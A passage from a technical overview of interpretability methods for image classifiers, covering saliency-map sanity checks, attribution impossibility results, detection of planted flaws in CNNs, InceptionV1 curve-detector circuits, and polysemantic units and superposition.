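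The method depends heavily on the expected relations. It reported a "blind spot" because the network did not link "attractive" with earrings, neckties or necklaces, but a network that ignores earrings when judging faces is not obviously defective. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with rosy cheeks, which are indirectly related to lipstick, and suggest leaving such doubtful pairs unlabelled. Using the network's own averages as the standard is also risky, because a bias that affected most pairs would look normal. The method covers only attributes that the network has an output for, so it could miss a reliance on lighting. Within these limits, it can flag an attribute such as lipstick without anyone suspecting it beforehand.

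### Whether the maps depend on the network

Attribution maps can look convincing for reasons unrelated to the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two checks. One replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. The other trains a second network on shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of the original. The second network can memorise the labels, but it cannot learn any real connection between images and classes. If a method produces much the same map in either case, the map cannot explain what the network learned.

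Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised. This fits Nie and colleagues' proof that guided backpropagation roughly recovers the input image. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced strikingly similar pictures.

Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of a network's layers and examined the maps from integrated gradients and a simpler method, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient. A bird was still recognisable in the maps, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. The bird remained visible because both methods multiply by the pixel values of the photograph, which had not changed. A person looking at the map could easily mistake the outline for evidence about the network.

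Some researchers responded by repairing the methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified the pixel-times-gradient method so that a handwritten 3 no longer showed up in the map of a network trained on shuffled labels. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the checks on eight methods and found that the methods that leave the gradient unmodified all respond to randomised weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the same check to a new type of classifier.

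Failing a check is much more informative than passing one. A method that produced meaningless noise from the network's weights would pass, because the noise would change when the weights changed.

### What attribution cannot guarantee

Integrated gradients and SHAP, another popular method, have two properties that seem to make them trustworthy. They are complete, which means the pixels' contributions add up to the difference between the image's score and that of a baseline, such as a black image. They are also linear, so if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, each pixel's contribution depends only on its own function.

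Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that these properties do not guarantee correct conclusions about how a network would respond to a changed image. An image with a single pixel shows the problem. Here are the scores from two networks at different brightness levels:

| Brightness | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
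| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 (the image) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Any complete method must give the pixel a contribution of 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 in both networks, even though brightening the pixel raises the first network's score and lowers the second's. If a network's score were 0 at both the baseline and the image, the contribution would be 0, even if the score changed steeply in between.

The general proof uses the same freedom. For any behaviour near the image and any chosen contribution, a sufficiently flexible network exists that has both, because its behaviour far from the image can be chosen to produce that contribution. If a researcher uses the contribution to decide whether the score depends on a feature, then in the worst case the probability of correctly saying yes and the probability of correctly saying no add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

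Like Geirhos and colleagues' theorem about extreme images, this one concerns the worst case, and training might rarely produce such networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested trained classifiers of digits, clothing and small photographs. They measured how well attribution methods could tell whether raising or lowering a pixel would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that pixel. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance. On images, so did plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover. These experiments are weaker evidence against using a map to spot a watermark, because they tested single pixels and people usually look at whole regions. The theorem, however, also applies to groups of pixels.

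Plain gradients do give the right answer about a small enough change. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature repeatedly and recording the output. Suppose the output can change no faster than *L* times the feature, and the researcher wants to detect any effect of at least ε when the feature changes by up to δ. With *n* randomly chosen values, the probability of detecting an effect is at least:

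1 − [1 − 2ε/(*L*δ)]ⁿ

If *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, ten tries give a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The number of tries needed rises steeply with the number of features, and searching ten pixels at once would take roughly 20,000. The researcher also has to choose the feature first, so this is a way to confirm a suspicion.

If two features carry almost the same information, equally accurate networks can rely on either one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, in that case, no ranking of features can simultaneously be faithful to each network, stay the same across networks and order every pair of features. For example, if lipstick and heavy makeup nearly always appear together, a network's reliance on one rather than the other may be an accident of its training run.

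### Planted flaws

Researchers can test all these methods by training a network with a known flaw and checking whether each method reveals it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, placed every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of bamboo. The resulting classifier chose the matching animal for 97% of backgrounds with no animal in them, so it had learned to use the background.

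They then measured how closely each attribution map resembled the correct one, on a scale where identical maps score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. They used two versions of the correct map. One spreads all the weight evenly over the background. The other adjusts those weights using the map the method produces for the background without the animal.

| Method | Even background | Adjusted background |
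|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods can reveal this flaw. The scores should be read with some caution, because the second version is partly built from the method being tested. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of an image, ranks first of the 15 methods on that version and second to last on the other. Guided backpropagation also scores well despite failing the randomisation check, so a map can cover the right region without depending much on what the network has learned.

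The methods were less useful for finding wrong labels. After the researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, the maps for those images looked much like the maps from a correctly trained network, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99.

In one study, 54 people saw maps and predictions from dog-breed classifiers and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier for sale. With gradients and with SmoothGrad, the median rating was 2 for the network with the background flaw and 4 for a sound network. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. People rejected networks with other defects more firmly, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong.

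Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether such explanations help users find a flaw they don't know to look for. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. The flawed networks relied on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to predict one class. Adding this signal to an image switched the network's prediction to that class more than 85% of the time.

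The results for the tag in the bone-age networks were:

| Method | Flawed network, tag present: similarity to a map of the tag alone | No tag: similarity between flawed and sound networks | Sound network, tag present: similarity to a map of the tag alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

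The methods highlight the tag when it is in the image and the network relies on it (first column), but they highlight it only somewhat less when the network ignores it (last column). A user who saw a highlighted tag could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network relies on it.

The middle column covers the case where a user has only images without the tag. A high value is bad because the flawed network's maps then look normal. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably reveals the flaw in this situation. Values around 0.37 mean that the maps differ considerably, but a user would normally have no sound network to compare against and would not know that a tag caused the difference. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

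TCAV, the method based on concept vectors, did better when the researchers tested for the tag and the stripes. It detected both and raised no false alarms on sound networks. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, it did not reveal the flaw. With influence functions, more of the top-ranked training images contained the planted signal when the network relied on it, but the user first had to choose a test image containing the signal.

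The researchers then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5, warning some of them about possible false signals. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Flawed, no warning | Flawed, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When people had no warning, every explanation made them more hesitant about the flawed network, lowering its rating from 4 to 3. But a 3 is not a rejection, and people who saw influence functions also gave sound networks a 3. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the flawed network.

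This is good evidence that these methods are mainly useful for confirming a suspicion. But *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation when the false signal is unknown, and argues that some may be effective. Results also vary between similar methods. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) reports that, on another network built with a planted flaw, a smoothed, squared version of integrated gradients was more faithful to the network than standard integrated gradients.

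### Attribution and synthetic images on the same network

Attribution needs an image that contains the cause of an error, whereas activation maximisation and related methods can construct such an image. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested both approaches on a ResNet50 with 12 planted flaws, each with a trigger that made the network give a particular wrong answer. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into the image, four were changes to the style of the whole image, and four were everyday objects. For example, a fork in the photograph could make the network answer "cicada".

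The researchers tested 16 attribution methods on images that all contained a pasted trigger, and measured how well each method's map matched the trigger's position. They repeated the test with a VGG-19. Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector. Plain gradients, LIME and three other methods did slightly better than the edge detector on average, and the rest did not.

To test the synthetic images, 100 people per method saw ten pictures for each flaw and chose the trigger from eight options. With the best method, people chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Two of the most successful methods optimise realistic-looking patches to make the network give the wrong answer. Activation maximisation with Fourier components, the technique from *Feature Visualization*, was among the worst. No method worked when the trigger was a change of style.

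Casper and colleagues also made synthetic images for ten inner units that strongly raised the wrong class's score. These images were less helpful than those made for the class itself. The researchers suggest that the network detects a trigger through several units together, and that each unit also responds to unrelated things. Even a unit with a large effect on the output can therefore be a poor place to look for the cause of an error.

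The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because one measures overlap with a region and the other measures multiple-choice answers. Attribution needs an image that contains the trigger, and it often missed the trigger even then, while the synthetic images gave people useful clues without any example of the error. Planted flaws are likely to be easier to find than real ones, since networks tend to learn them very strongly.

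The following year, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reported new methods for the same network. One of them, RFLA-Gen2, beat the 49% record. Contestants also had to name the objects that triggered the network's four secret flaws: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

| Entry | How it works | Secret triggers named |
|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Trains an image generator to make misleading patches | 4 of 4 |
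| TextCAVs | Tests a class's sensitivity to concepts given as words | 4 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Uses activation maximisation to make varied images | 3 of 4 |
| FEUD | Reconstructs a trigger, describes it in words and redraws it | 3 of 4 |
| SNAFUE | Searches a collection of natural patches | 1 of 4 |

This test is much closer to discovery than the earlier ones, because the contestants had no list of possible triggers. But they knew that the flaws existed, that everyday objects caused them, and which wrong answers to investigate. Both entries that named all four triggers compared the flawed network with a sound one. TextCAVs, for example, listed the concepts that affected a class in the flawed network but not in an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Someone checking a new network may have no sound version to compare it with.

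Prototype Generation explains why ordinary activation maximisation can miss a flaw. Maximising a class score tends to produce the strongest normal features of the class, which hide the weaker trigger. The paper reports better results after changing the objective, though normal features still dominated some of the images.

### Flaws that nobody planted

SNAFUE did worst on the secret triggers, but its developers had already used it to find flaws that nobody had planted. As Casper and colleagues describe it in their 2023 study, the method first makes synthetic patches that push a network towards a chosen wrong answer. It then searches about 265,000 natural image patches for those that produce similar activations, pastes them into photographs, and keeps the ten that mislead the network most.

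The researchers applied SNAFUE to a ResNet-18, pairing each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes that the network most often confused with it. For all but one of the 5,000 pairs, they found at least one natural patch that produced the chosen error on at least one photograph. Of the 50,000 patches they kept, 6.9% produced the error on at least half of the photographs, compared with 10.4% of patches cut from photographs of the wrong class.

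Some of the errors probably come from the training photographs. Adding a cat made the network classify an envelope as a carton, and adding a young child made it classify a bicycle built for two as a tricycle. Other errors suggest that the network fails to distinguish things it represents similarly, such as red cars and fiddler crabs, or black-and-white birds and killer whales.

The search was much less successful for unrelated classes. When the researchers tried to make the network mistake clothing for traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the photographs. SNAFUE finds only flaws that a small pasted patch can trigger, so it would miss a reliance on lighting or on the style of the whole picture.

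## Reading the weights of the curve detectors in InceptionV1

Anyone with a trained network's weights can try to work out from them how a unit comes to respond as it does. A team at OpenAI did this for ten units of InceptionV1 that respond to curves. They also collected most of the other kinds of evidence on the same units, so their study is a good test of how far the methods support one another.

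### Why only first-layer filters look like pictures

Researchers can display a first-layer filter as a small picture because its weights apply directly to the colours of pixels. In later layers, the weights apply to other units. The curve units are in layer mixed3b, whose input comes from the 256 units of mixed3a. A filter of 5 by 5 positions has 25 weights for each of those units, or 6,400 in total. There is no natural way to show 256 channels as colours, and we cannot interpret a weight of 0.4 from unit 120 unless we know what that unit responds to. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, therefore divides the work into understanding the units and then understanding the weights between them.

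Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) explain the second step in *Visualizing Weights*. They take one unit and find the earlier units with the largest weights to it. For each pair, they display the 5-by-5 grid of weights next to synthetic images of the two units. Activity at a position with a positive weight excites the later unit, and activity at a position with a negative weight inhibits it. The synthetic images identify the units, much as variable names identify values in a computer program, so a misleading image leads readers to misread the weights.

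InceptionV1 adds a complication, because it compresses the 256 maps into a smaller set before applying the 5-by-5 filters. The units in the smaller set often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers usually skip them by multiplying the weights on either side, so a weight of 2 into an intermediate unit and a weight of 3 out of it count as a weight of 6. This ignores the ReLU in between, which can hide a connection completely. Suppose a unit detects a difference in fine texture between the left side of a patch, *h*, and the right side, *l*:

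output = max(0, *h* − *l*) + max(0, *l* − *h*)

The multiplied weight for *h* is 1 − 1 = 0, yet *h* can still affect the output, which is 3 when *h* = 3 and *l* = 0. Voss and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in a real boundary detector in mixed3b.

There are also too many weights to examine them all. The researchers start with the largest and don't know how much of a unit's behaviour depends on the many small ones.

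### What excites the ten units

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) wanted to make progress on a dispute about whether the units inside networks respond to properties that people can name. Curves suited this purpose because they are only a modest step beyond edges, and most researchers already accepted that units detect edges. Curves are also easy to draw, and the units that detect them are close enough to the input that the team could trace every connection back to the pixels.

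The synthetic images for these units always showed curves, even when the researchers added a term that rewarded variety. This is evidence that curves themselves cause the response, and it makes it unlikely that any of them responds about as strongly to a second pattern.

To see how the units respond to ordinary images, the researchers looked at image patches from the whole range of one unit, number 379. They used the sum before the ReLU, so that inhibition would show too:

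| Sum before the ReLU | Typical patches |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the synthetic image |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves, such as ones that are too flat or slightly off-angle |
| Near zero | Straight lines, patches without arcs, and some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

The average sum was about −200, and the unit was active in only 11% of cases.

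Many of the image patches that most excited the unit showed clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. The researchers checked this by calculating how much each mixed3a unit had contributed to its activation. The unit's value before the ReLU is a weighted sum, so each contribution is an activation times a weight, and the usual differences between attribution methods don't arise. Synthetic images made from these contributions showed that the unit was responding to the curves in the patches.

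Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 patches by hand without seeing the activations. Patches that strongly activated the unit nearly always contained a suitable curve. But strong activations are very rare, and most of the patches he classed as curves probably came from the much larger group that activated the unit weakly or not at all. The researchers think labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves explain at least part of this result.

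They argued that a strong activation should count for more than a weak one, so they weighted each activation by its size. For example, if a unit has an activation of 1 on 10% of patches and 20 on 0.5%, each group adds 0.1 to the unit's average activation. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of unit 379's average activation.

That figure is less impressive than the synthetic images would suggest. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images that excite the unit by mistake. The images made from contributions revealed faint curves in many of the patches he had labelled as something else. However, the researchers judged those images themselves, and they were expecting to see curves. I would want independent raters to judge them before accepting that the unit's weaker activations have no other significant function.

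Clean curves at a chosen angle are rare in photographs, so the researchers drew their own and varied the angle and radius. The best drawings raised the detectors' activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Colour and lighting made little difference, which is evidence against the detectors responding to some material or object that happens to be curved.

Straight edges at the right angle also excited the units slightly, so perhaps any shape with suitably angled edges would excite them strongly. To test this, the researchers drew corners made of two straight lines and rounded them in stages. A sharp corner excited a unit when one of its lines ran along the unit's preferred curve, and excited it most when the two lines together came closest to that curve. The maximum activation rose with each rounder version, so the units respond more strongly to curves than to corners.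 The drawings also exposed a weakness, because barely perceptible changes in angle or radius could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

Finally, the researchers rotated photographs that activated one of the units. As its activation fell, the activation of the unit for the next angle rose, which shows that the units detect rotated versions of the same pattern. The units leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of angles. Units that respond to curves at two angles help to fill these gaps, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors.

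### The weights going in and out

These experiments establish what the units respond to, and the incoming weights help explain why. The preceding layer, mixed3a, contains line detectors and simpler curve detectors. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows the weights from these simpler curve detectors to the ones in mixed3b. Between two detectors for similar angles, the positive weights in the 5-by-5 grid form a curve, so the later unit responds most when there are short pieces of curve all along a longer one. Between detectors for opposing angles, the weights along the same path are negative.

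Suppose the path covers five positions, with weights of 2 from the matching detector and −2 from the opposing one, and a bias of −10:

| Image | Sum before the ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Full curve: matching detector at 3 in all five positions | 30 − 10 = 20 | 20 |
| Straight line: matching detector at 3 in two positions | 12 − 10 = 2 | 2 |
| Opposing curve: opposing detector at 3 in all five positions | −30 − 10 = −40 | 0 |

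The numbers are made up, but the order matches what the researchers found in real patches. This agreement is valuable because the weights and the patches are separate sources of evidence. The researchers also found no hint in the large weights of a second pattern that might excite the units, although they could not explain many of the smaller weights.

The same grid of weights helps to explain the selectivity of the mixed3b unit and shows part of the role of the mixed3a unit.

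The outgoing weights connect the ten curve detectors to units in the next layer that respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, and Olah and colleagues report that those units use the curve detectors in the expected way. This is evidence against the network detecting curves and then not using them, as with unit B in the zebra example. But it covers only the next layer, and many layers separate these units from the class scores.

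Reading weights can also suggest what effect an ablation should have. InceptionV1 has separate units for animals' heads and necks facing left and facing right. Olah reports that removing the right-facing detector caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This is direct evidence that the detector affects the output, though it is not one of the curve detectors.

### Writing the weights by hand

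To test whether they understood the curve detectors, the researchers tried to build them without training. They wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network from their description of the algorithm. It covered hundreds of units over five layers: edge detectors fed into simple line detectors, which fed into better line detectors and early curve detectors, and finally into full curve detectors. The whole circuit has around 50,000 weights, but it can be described much more briefly because many of its units are rotated copies of one another.

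*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the hand-written units with the learned ones on drawn curves. Their responses were approximately the same across a range of angles and radii, which shows that the description works in practice and is not merely plausible.

The comparison covers what the units respond to, but doesn't measure how much of InceptionV1's accuracy the hand-written units can recover. Measuring that would require putting them into InceptionV1 and counting how many photographs it still classifies correctly. The hand-written units also handle varied colours and textures less well than the learned ones, so the description is incomplete in at least that respect.

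Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, treats the study as an example of taking a mechanism apart and rebuilding it. He concludes from the match that the researchers' account accurately reflects how the learned circuit is organised. The match alone cannot show this, since different weights can produce similar responses. But the learned weights also have the structure that the account describes, which makes the conclusion much more convincing.

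### How far the result extends

The researchers chose the curve detectors partly because they were easy to test, but the study took months instead of the week they had expected. In 2020, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers.

Units are harder to label just one layer later. Unit 406 in mixed4a looked like a curve detector that also responded, for no obvious reason, at two other angles. Photographs showed that it was detecting the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. Units with several unrelated meanings are a more serious obstacle. If two connected units have five meanings each, the connection between them could stand for 25 relationships.

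The researchers also saw curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, but described this evidence as anecdotal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) provided a more detailed comparison by tracing a detector for upper-half curves in a vision transformer. Colour-contrast features fed into a line detector, line detectors into a curve detector, and line and curve detectors together into a more complex curve detector. InceptionV1 has a very different design but builds its curves in much the same order. This is good evidence that the algorithm is not specific to one network, though it is only one more example.

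### Tracing connections automatically

Researchers have tried to replace the manual work with programs that find the important connections. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) took the curve studies as a template and extracted circuits by deleting connections. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* applied pruning to the class outputs of AlexNet. Circuits that kept a median of 5.0% of the connections reached 85% of the original score on a test of how well the pruned circuit can replace the full one.

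The score peaked at 188% of the original, with a median of 13.3% of the connections left. The researchers suggest that the full network has to use inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways, which pruning removes. A circuit that scores much higher than the original also behaves differently from it, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the circuit shows how the full network works.

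*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes another approach, which is to ablate one feature, find what changes most in the next layer, and match that change to another feature. Its features are directions in activation space instead of single units, because units that respond to several unrelated things had limited the earlier work on later layers.

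In *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), removing automatically discovered circuits from vision transformers lowered accuracy by 33.85 percentage points, while removing the same number of randomly chosen parts lowered it by 0.81 points. This shows that the circuits matter to the output. However, many of the random parts may be barely active on the images in question, so removing equally active parts would be a stricter comparison.

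*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) went further by testing whether circuits in CLIP were enough on their own. The researchers kept only the features in a circuit, disrupted all the others with noise, and then restored the others in order of activation. The circuit was not enough by itself, but restoring 3% to 4% of the other features brought the output almost back to normal. When they kept a random set of features of the same size instead, the output hardly recovered, however many others they restored. The circuit therefore did something the rest of the network could not replace, but it also needed some features that the tracing had left out.

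These programs make connections easier to find, but someone still has to establish what the connected parts respond to. The choice of parts can also change the interpretation, even for curves. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) returned to InceptionV1 and looked for small groups of directions that work together. One group covered every angle, including those that fall between the angles of the original units. On this view, the layer represents the angle of a curve as a continuous quantity, and the ten curve detectors are separate samples of it.

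## Filters that respond to several unrelated things

Most of the methods described so far try to explain single filters. Researchers make a picture of what activates a filter, name the filter, or switch it off and count the network's errors. These methods work best when each filter responds to one thing, but some filters respond strongly to several unrelated things. These are called mixed, or polysemantic, units.

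### A unit for cats, foxes and cars

Unit 55 in mixed4e, one of InceptionV1's later layers, responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. *Feature Visualization* revealed all three by adding the term that rewards variety.

A unit is mixed when no ordinary word covers the things it responds to, such as cats, foxes and cars. Unit 9 in mixed5a is not mixed, even though it responds to a variety of things, because they are all kinds of ball.

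A single synthetic image can omit some of the things such a unit responds to. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph*, argue that when a filter has several patterns, the image either shows one of them or comes out chaotic. The image can also blend the patterns. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a late-layer unit for which optimisation kept producing the same mixture of a yellow dog and a bathtub, wherever it started. A viewer might look for a concept that links dogs and baths, when the unit may respond to either one alone.

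A single label has a similar problem. Suppose a unit's most active region covers 200 pixels, with 80 on cats, 60 on foxes and 60 on cars, and cats cover 400 pixels in the dataset. Network Dissection's overlap score for "cat" is then 80/(200 + 400 − 80), or about 0.15. This is far above the cut-off of 0.04, so the unit counts as a cat detector even though 60% of its region lies on other things. A researcher who trusted the label would be puzzled if removing the unit made the network worse at recognising cars.

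### Are units better than random directions?

If some units are mixed, it may be better to study directions, which are weighted combinations of units. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Researchers can find exemplars for any direction as they do for a unit, by ranking photographs by the response they produce.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared single units with random directions, which are sums of a layer's unit activations with random weights. They used each to rank images that were not in the training set, both for a handwritten-digit network and for AlexNet. The top images for a random direction had as much in common as the top images for a unit. One random direction in the digit network, for example, picked out twos with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that units are no better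 than random directions for finding meaning in a layer.

They judged this by eye, from a few rows of top images, and did not count how often it was true. Bau and colleagues did count, using Network Dissection. They rotated a layer's axes, which replaces its units with the same number of random directions at right angles to one another. A layer with two units shows what this does. Suppose unit 1 detects dogs and unit 2 detects cars, and rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

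| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | (*a*₁ + *a*₂)/√2 | (*a*₂ − *a*₁)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 0 | 2.8 | −2.8 |
| Car | 0 | 4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The rotation has turned two clear detectors into one direction that responds equally to dogs and cars and another that contrasts them. No information is lost, because a later layer can recover the original activations by rotating back.

Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. The number of different concepts that individual units detected fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, and the number fell in both. To check that the rotated layer was still just as useful, they froze the lower layers of a network with 50.3% accuracy and retrained the upper ones. Accuracy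 rose to 51.9% with the original axes and 51.7% with rotated ones.

The two findings come from different tests, so they need not conflict. Szegedy and colleagues asked whether the few images that activate a direction most strongly look alike. Bau and colleagues asked whether a direction's strong responses match one named concept across a whole dataset, which is much more demanding. Zhou and colleagues describe a random direction that passes the first test but does poorly on the second. Its top image patches consistently showed heads, but its overlap with heads over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit. Olah and colleagues also found that random directions often seem meaningful, but less often than units do.

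The count is the stronger evidence, so units seem to be special compared with random directions. A plausible reason is that the ReLU acts on each unit separately, which encourages features to line up with units during training. How strongly they line up depends on how the network is trained. Zhou and colleagues found far fewer detectors in a network trained with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations, although its accuracy was slightly higher (50.5% against 50.0%). They suspect that this rescaling makes it easier for the network's axes to rotate during training.

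However, the rotation test shows only that units are better than random directions, not that they are better than carefully chosen ones. In Colin and colleagues' 2024 experiments, people predicted the responses of chosen directions better than those of units.

### Concepts spread over several filters

A network that recognises complex scenes probably needs more concepts than a layer has filters, so at least some concepts should involve several filters at once. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured how common this is. They took the 682 concepts in Bau and colleagues' dataset that have pixel-by-pixel outlines and, for each one, learned a weighted combination of all the filters in a layer of AlexNet:

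*p*(concept at this position) = σ(*w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*m*ₙ)

Here *m*₁ is 1 if the first filter's activation at that position is among its top 0.5%, and 0 otherwise. They ran a similar test on whole images, asking only whether the concept was present somewhere. The table shows how often the combination did at least as well as the best single filter on new images:

| Convolutional layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
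|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining the concept | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Detecting it in an image | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

These percentages are less impressive than they look. A combination of filters can always match a single filter by giving the others zero weight, so with enough training images it should rarely do worse. Most of the failures involved concepts with very few examples. On the detection task in layer 5, 103 of the 133 failures were for concepts with at most 20 positive training images.

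The number of filters needed is more informative. Fong and Vedaldi kept only the filters with the largest weights and learned new weights for them. In layer 5, outlining worked best with about 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. On the detection task, scenes needed about 15 filters, and most other kinds of concept stopped improving by about 50. These groups are small compared with the whole layer but much larger than a single filter. For parts and materials, adding more filters made the results worse, which Fong and Vedaldi attributed to unstable training. The exact numbers therefore partly reflect how they fitted the weights.

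They also looked at filters shared by several concepts. Filter 66 in layer 5 suited sheep, horses and cows, and seemed to respond to the torsos of farm animals. These concepts are related, so the filter is not mixed in the way that unit 55 is. About 15% of the filters in layer 1 were each the best single filter for at least 20 concepts on the outlining task. Some sharing there was unavoidable, since there were nearly 11 concepts for each filter.

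Labels for single filters still have some value. For 82% of concepts in layer 5, a filter's own overlap with the concept was significantly correlated with its weight in the combination. A labelled filter therefore tends to contribute to its concept, but the label doesn't show which other filters contribute. In many images, the best single filter for a concept had no overlap with it, often because the filter's activation never reached the threshold. Pictures of the filter's strongest responses would leave these images out.

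Like other probes, these combinations show where a layer holds information, not whether later layers use it.

### How a layer can store more features than it has units

The leading explanation for mixed units is superposition. A layer with *n* units can have at most *n* directions at right angles to one another. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) explains that in superposition a network stores more features than that, so their directions have to overlap. The features then interfere with one another, and the network relies on nonlinear steps such as the ReLU to suppress the interference.

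The smallest useful case is three features in two units. Place the directions for "cat", "car" and "grass" 120 degrees apart, each with length 1:

- cat = (0.87, 0.5)
- car = (−0.87, 0.5)
- grass = (0, −1)

A later layer reads a feature by multiplying the two activations by the feature's weights and adding the results. The activations here can be negative, like the sums before a ReLU.

| Image contains | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat reading | Car reading | Grass reading |
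|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Car | −0.87 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Grass | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which leaves the right answer. When a cat and a car appear together, both of their readings fall to 0.5. When all three features appear, all the readings are zero. The arrangement therefore works only if the features rarely occur together.

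Unit 2 is a mixed unit that responds equally to cats and cars. An image containing both excites it twice as much as an image of only one, so activation maximisation would tend to produce a hybrid. This could explain the picture of the dog and the bathtub, but nobody has shown that it does.

In this example, ablating unit 2 by setting it to zero lowers the cat reading on a cat image from 1 to 0.75, and the car reading on a car image by the same amount. It lowers the grass reading on a grass image from 1 to 0. The grass reading therefore depends most on unit 2, which represents grass with a negative value, even though the images that excite the unit most show cats and cars.

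The example shows that superposition can produce mixed units, but it doesn't establish that superposition produced unit 55. That unit might instead respond to a shape that has no name and that cats' faces and car bodies share. One way to test the superposition explanation is to look for the hidden directions and check whether they are clearer than the units.

### Splitting a filter's responses after training

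Before researchers took up learned directions, Zhang, Cao and colleagues tried to separate the patterns that a single filter responds to. They noticed that a filter in a late layer may respond to both the head and the neck of a horse, which produces several peaks on its feature map. Their explanatory graph sorts these peaks into separate nodes, one for each part, without using part labels.

The method relies on the layout of objects. If a peak really marks a part, other filters should respond to neighbouring parts at fairly constant distances. The procedure starts at the top convolutional layer and works down:

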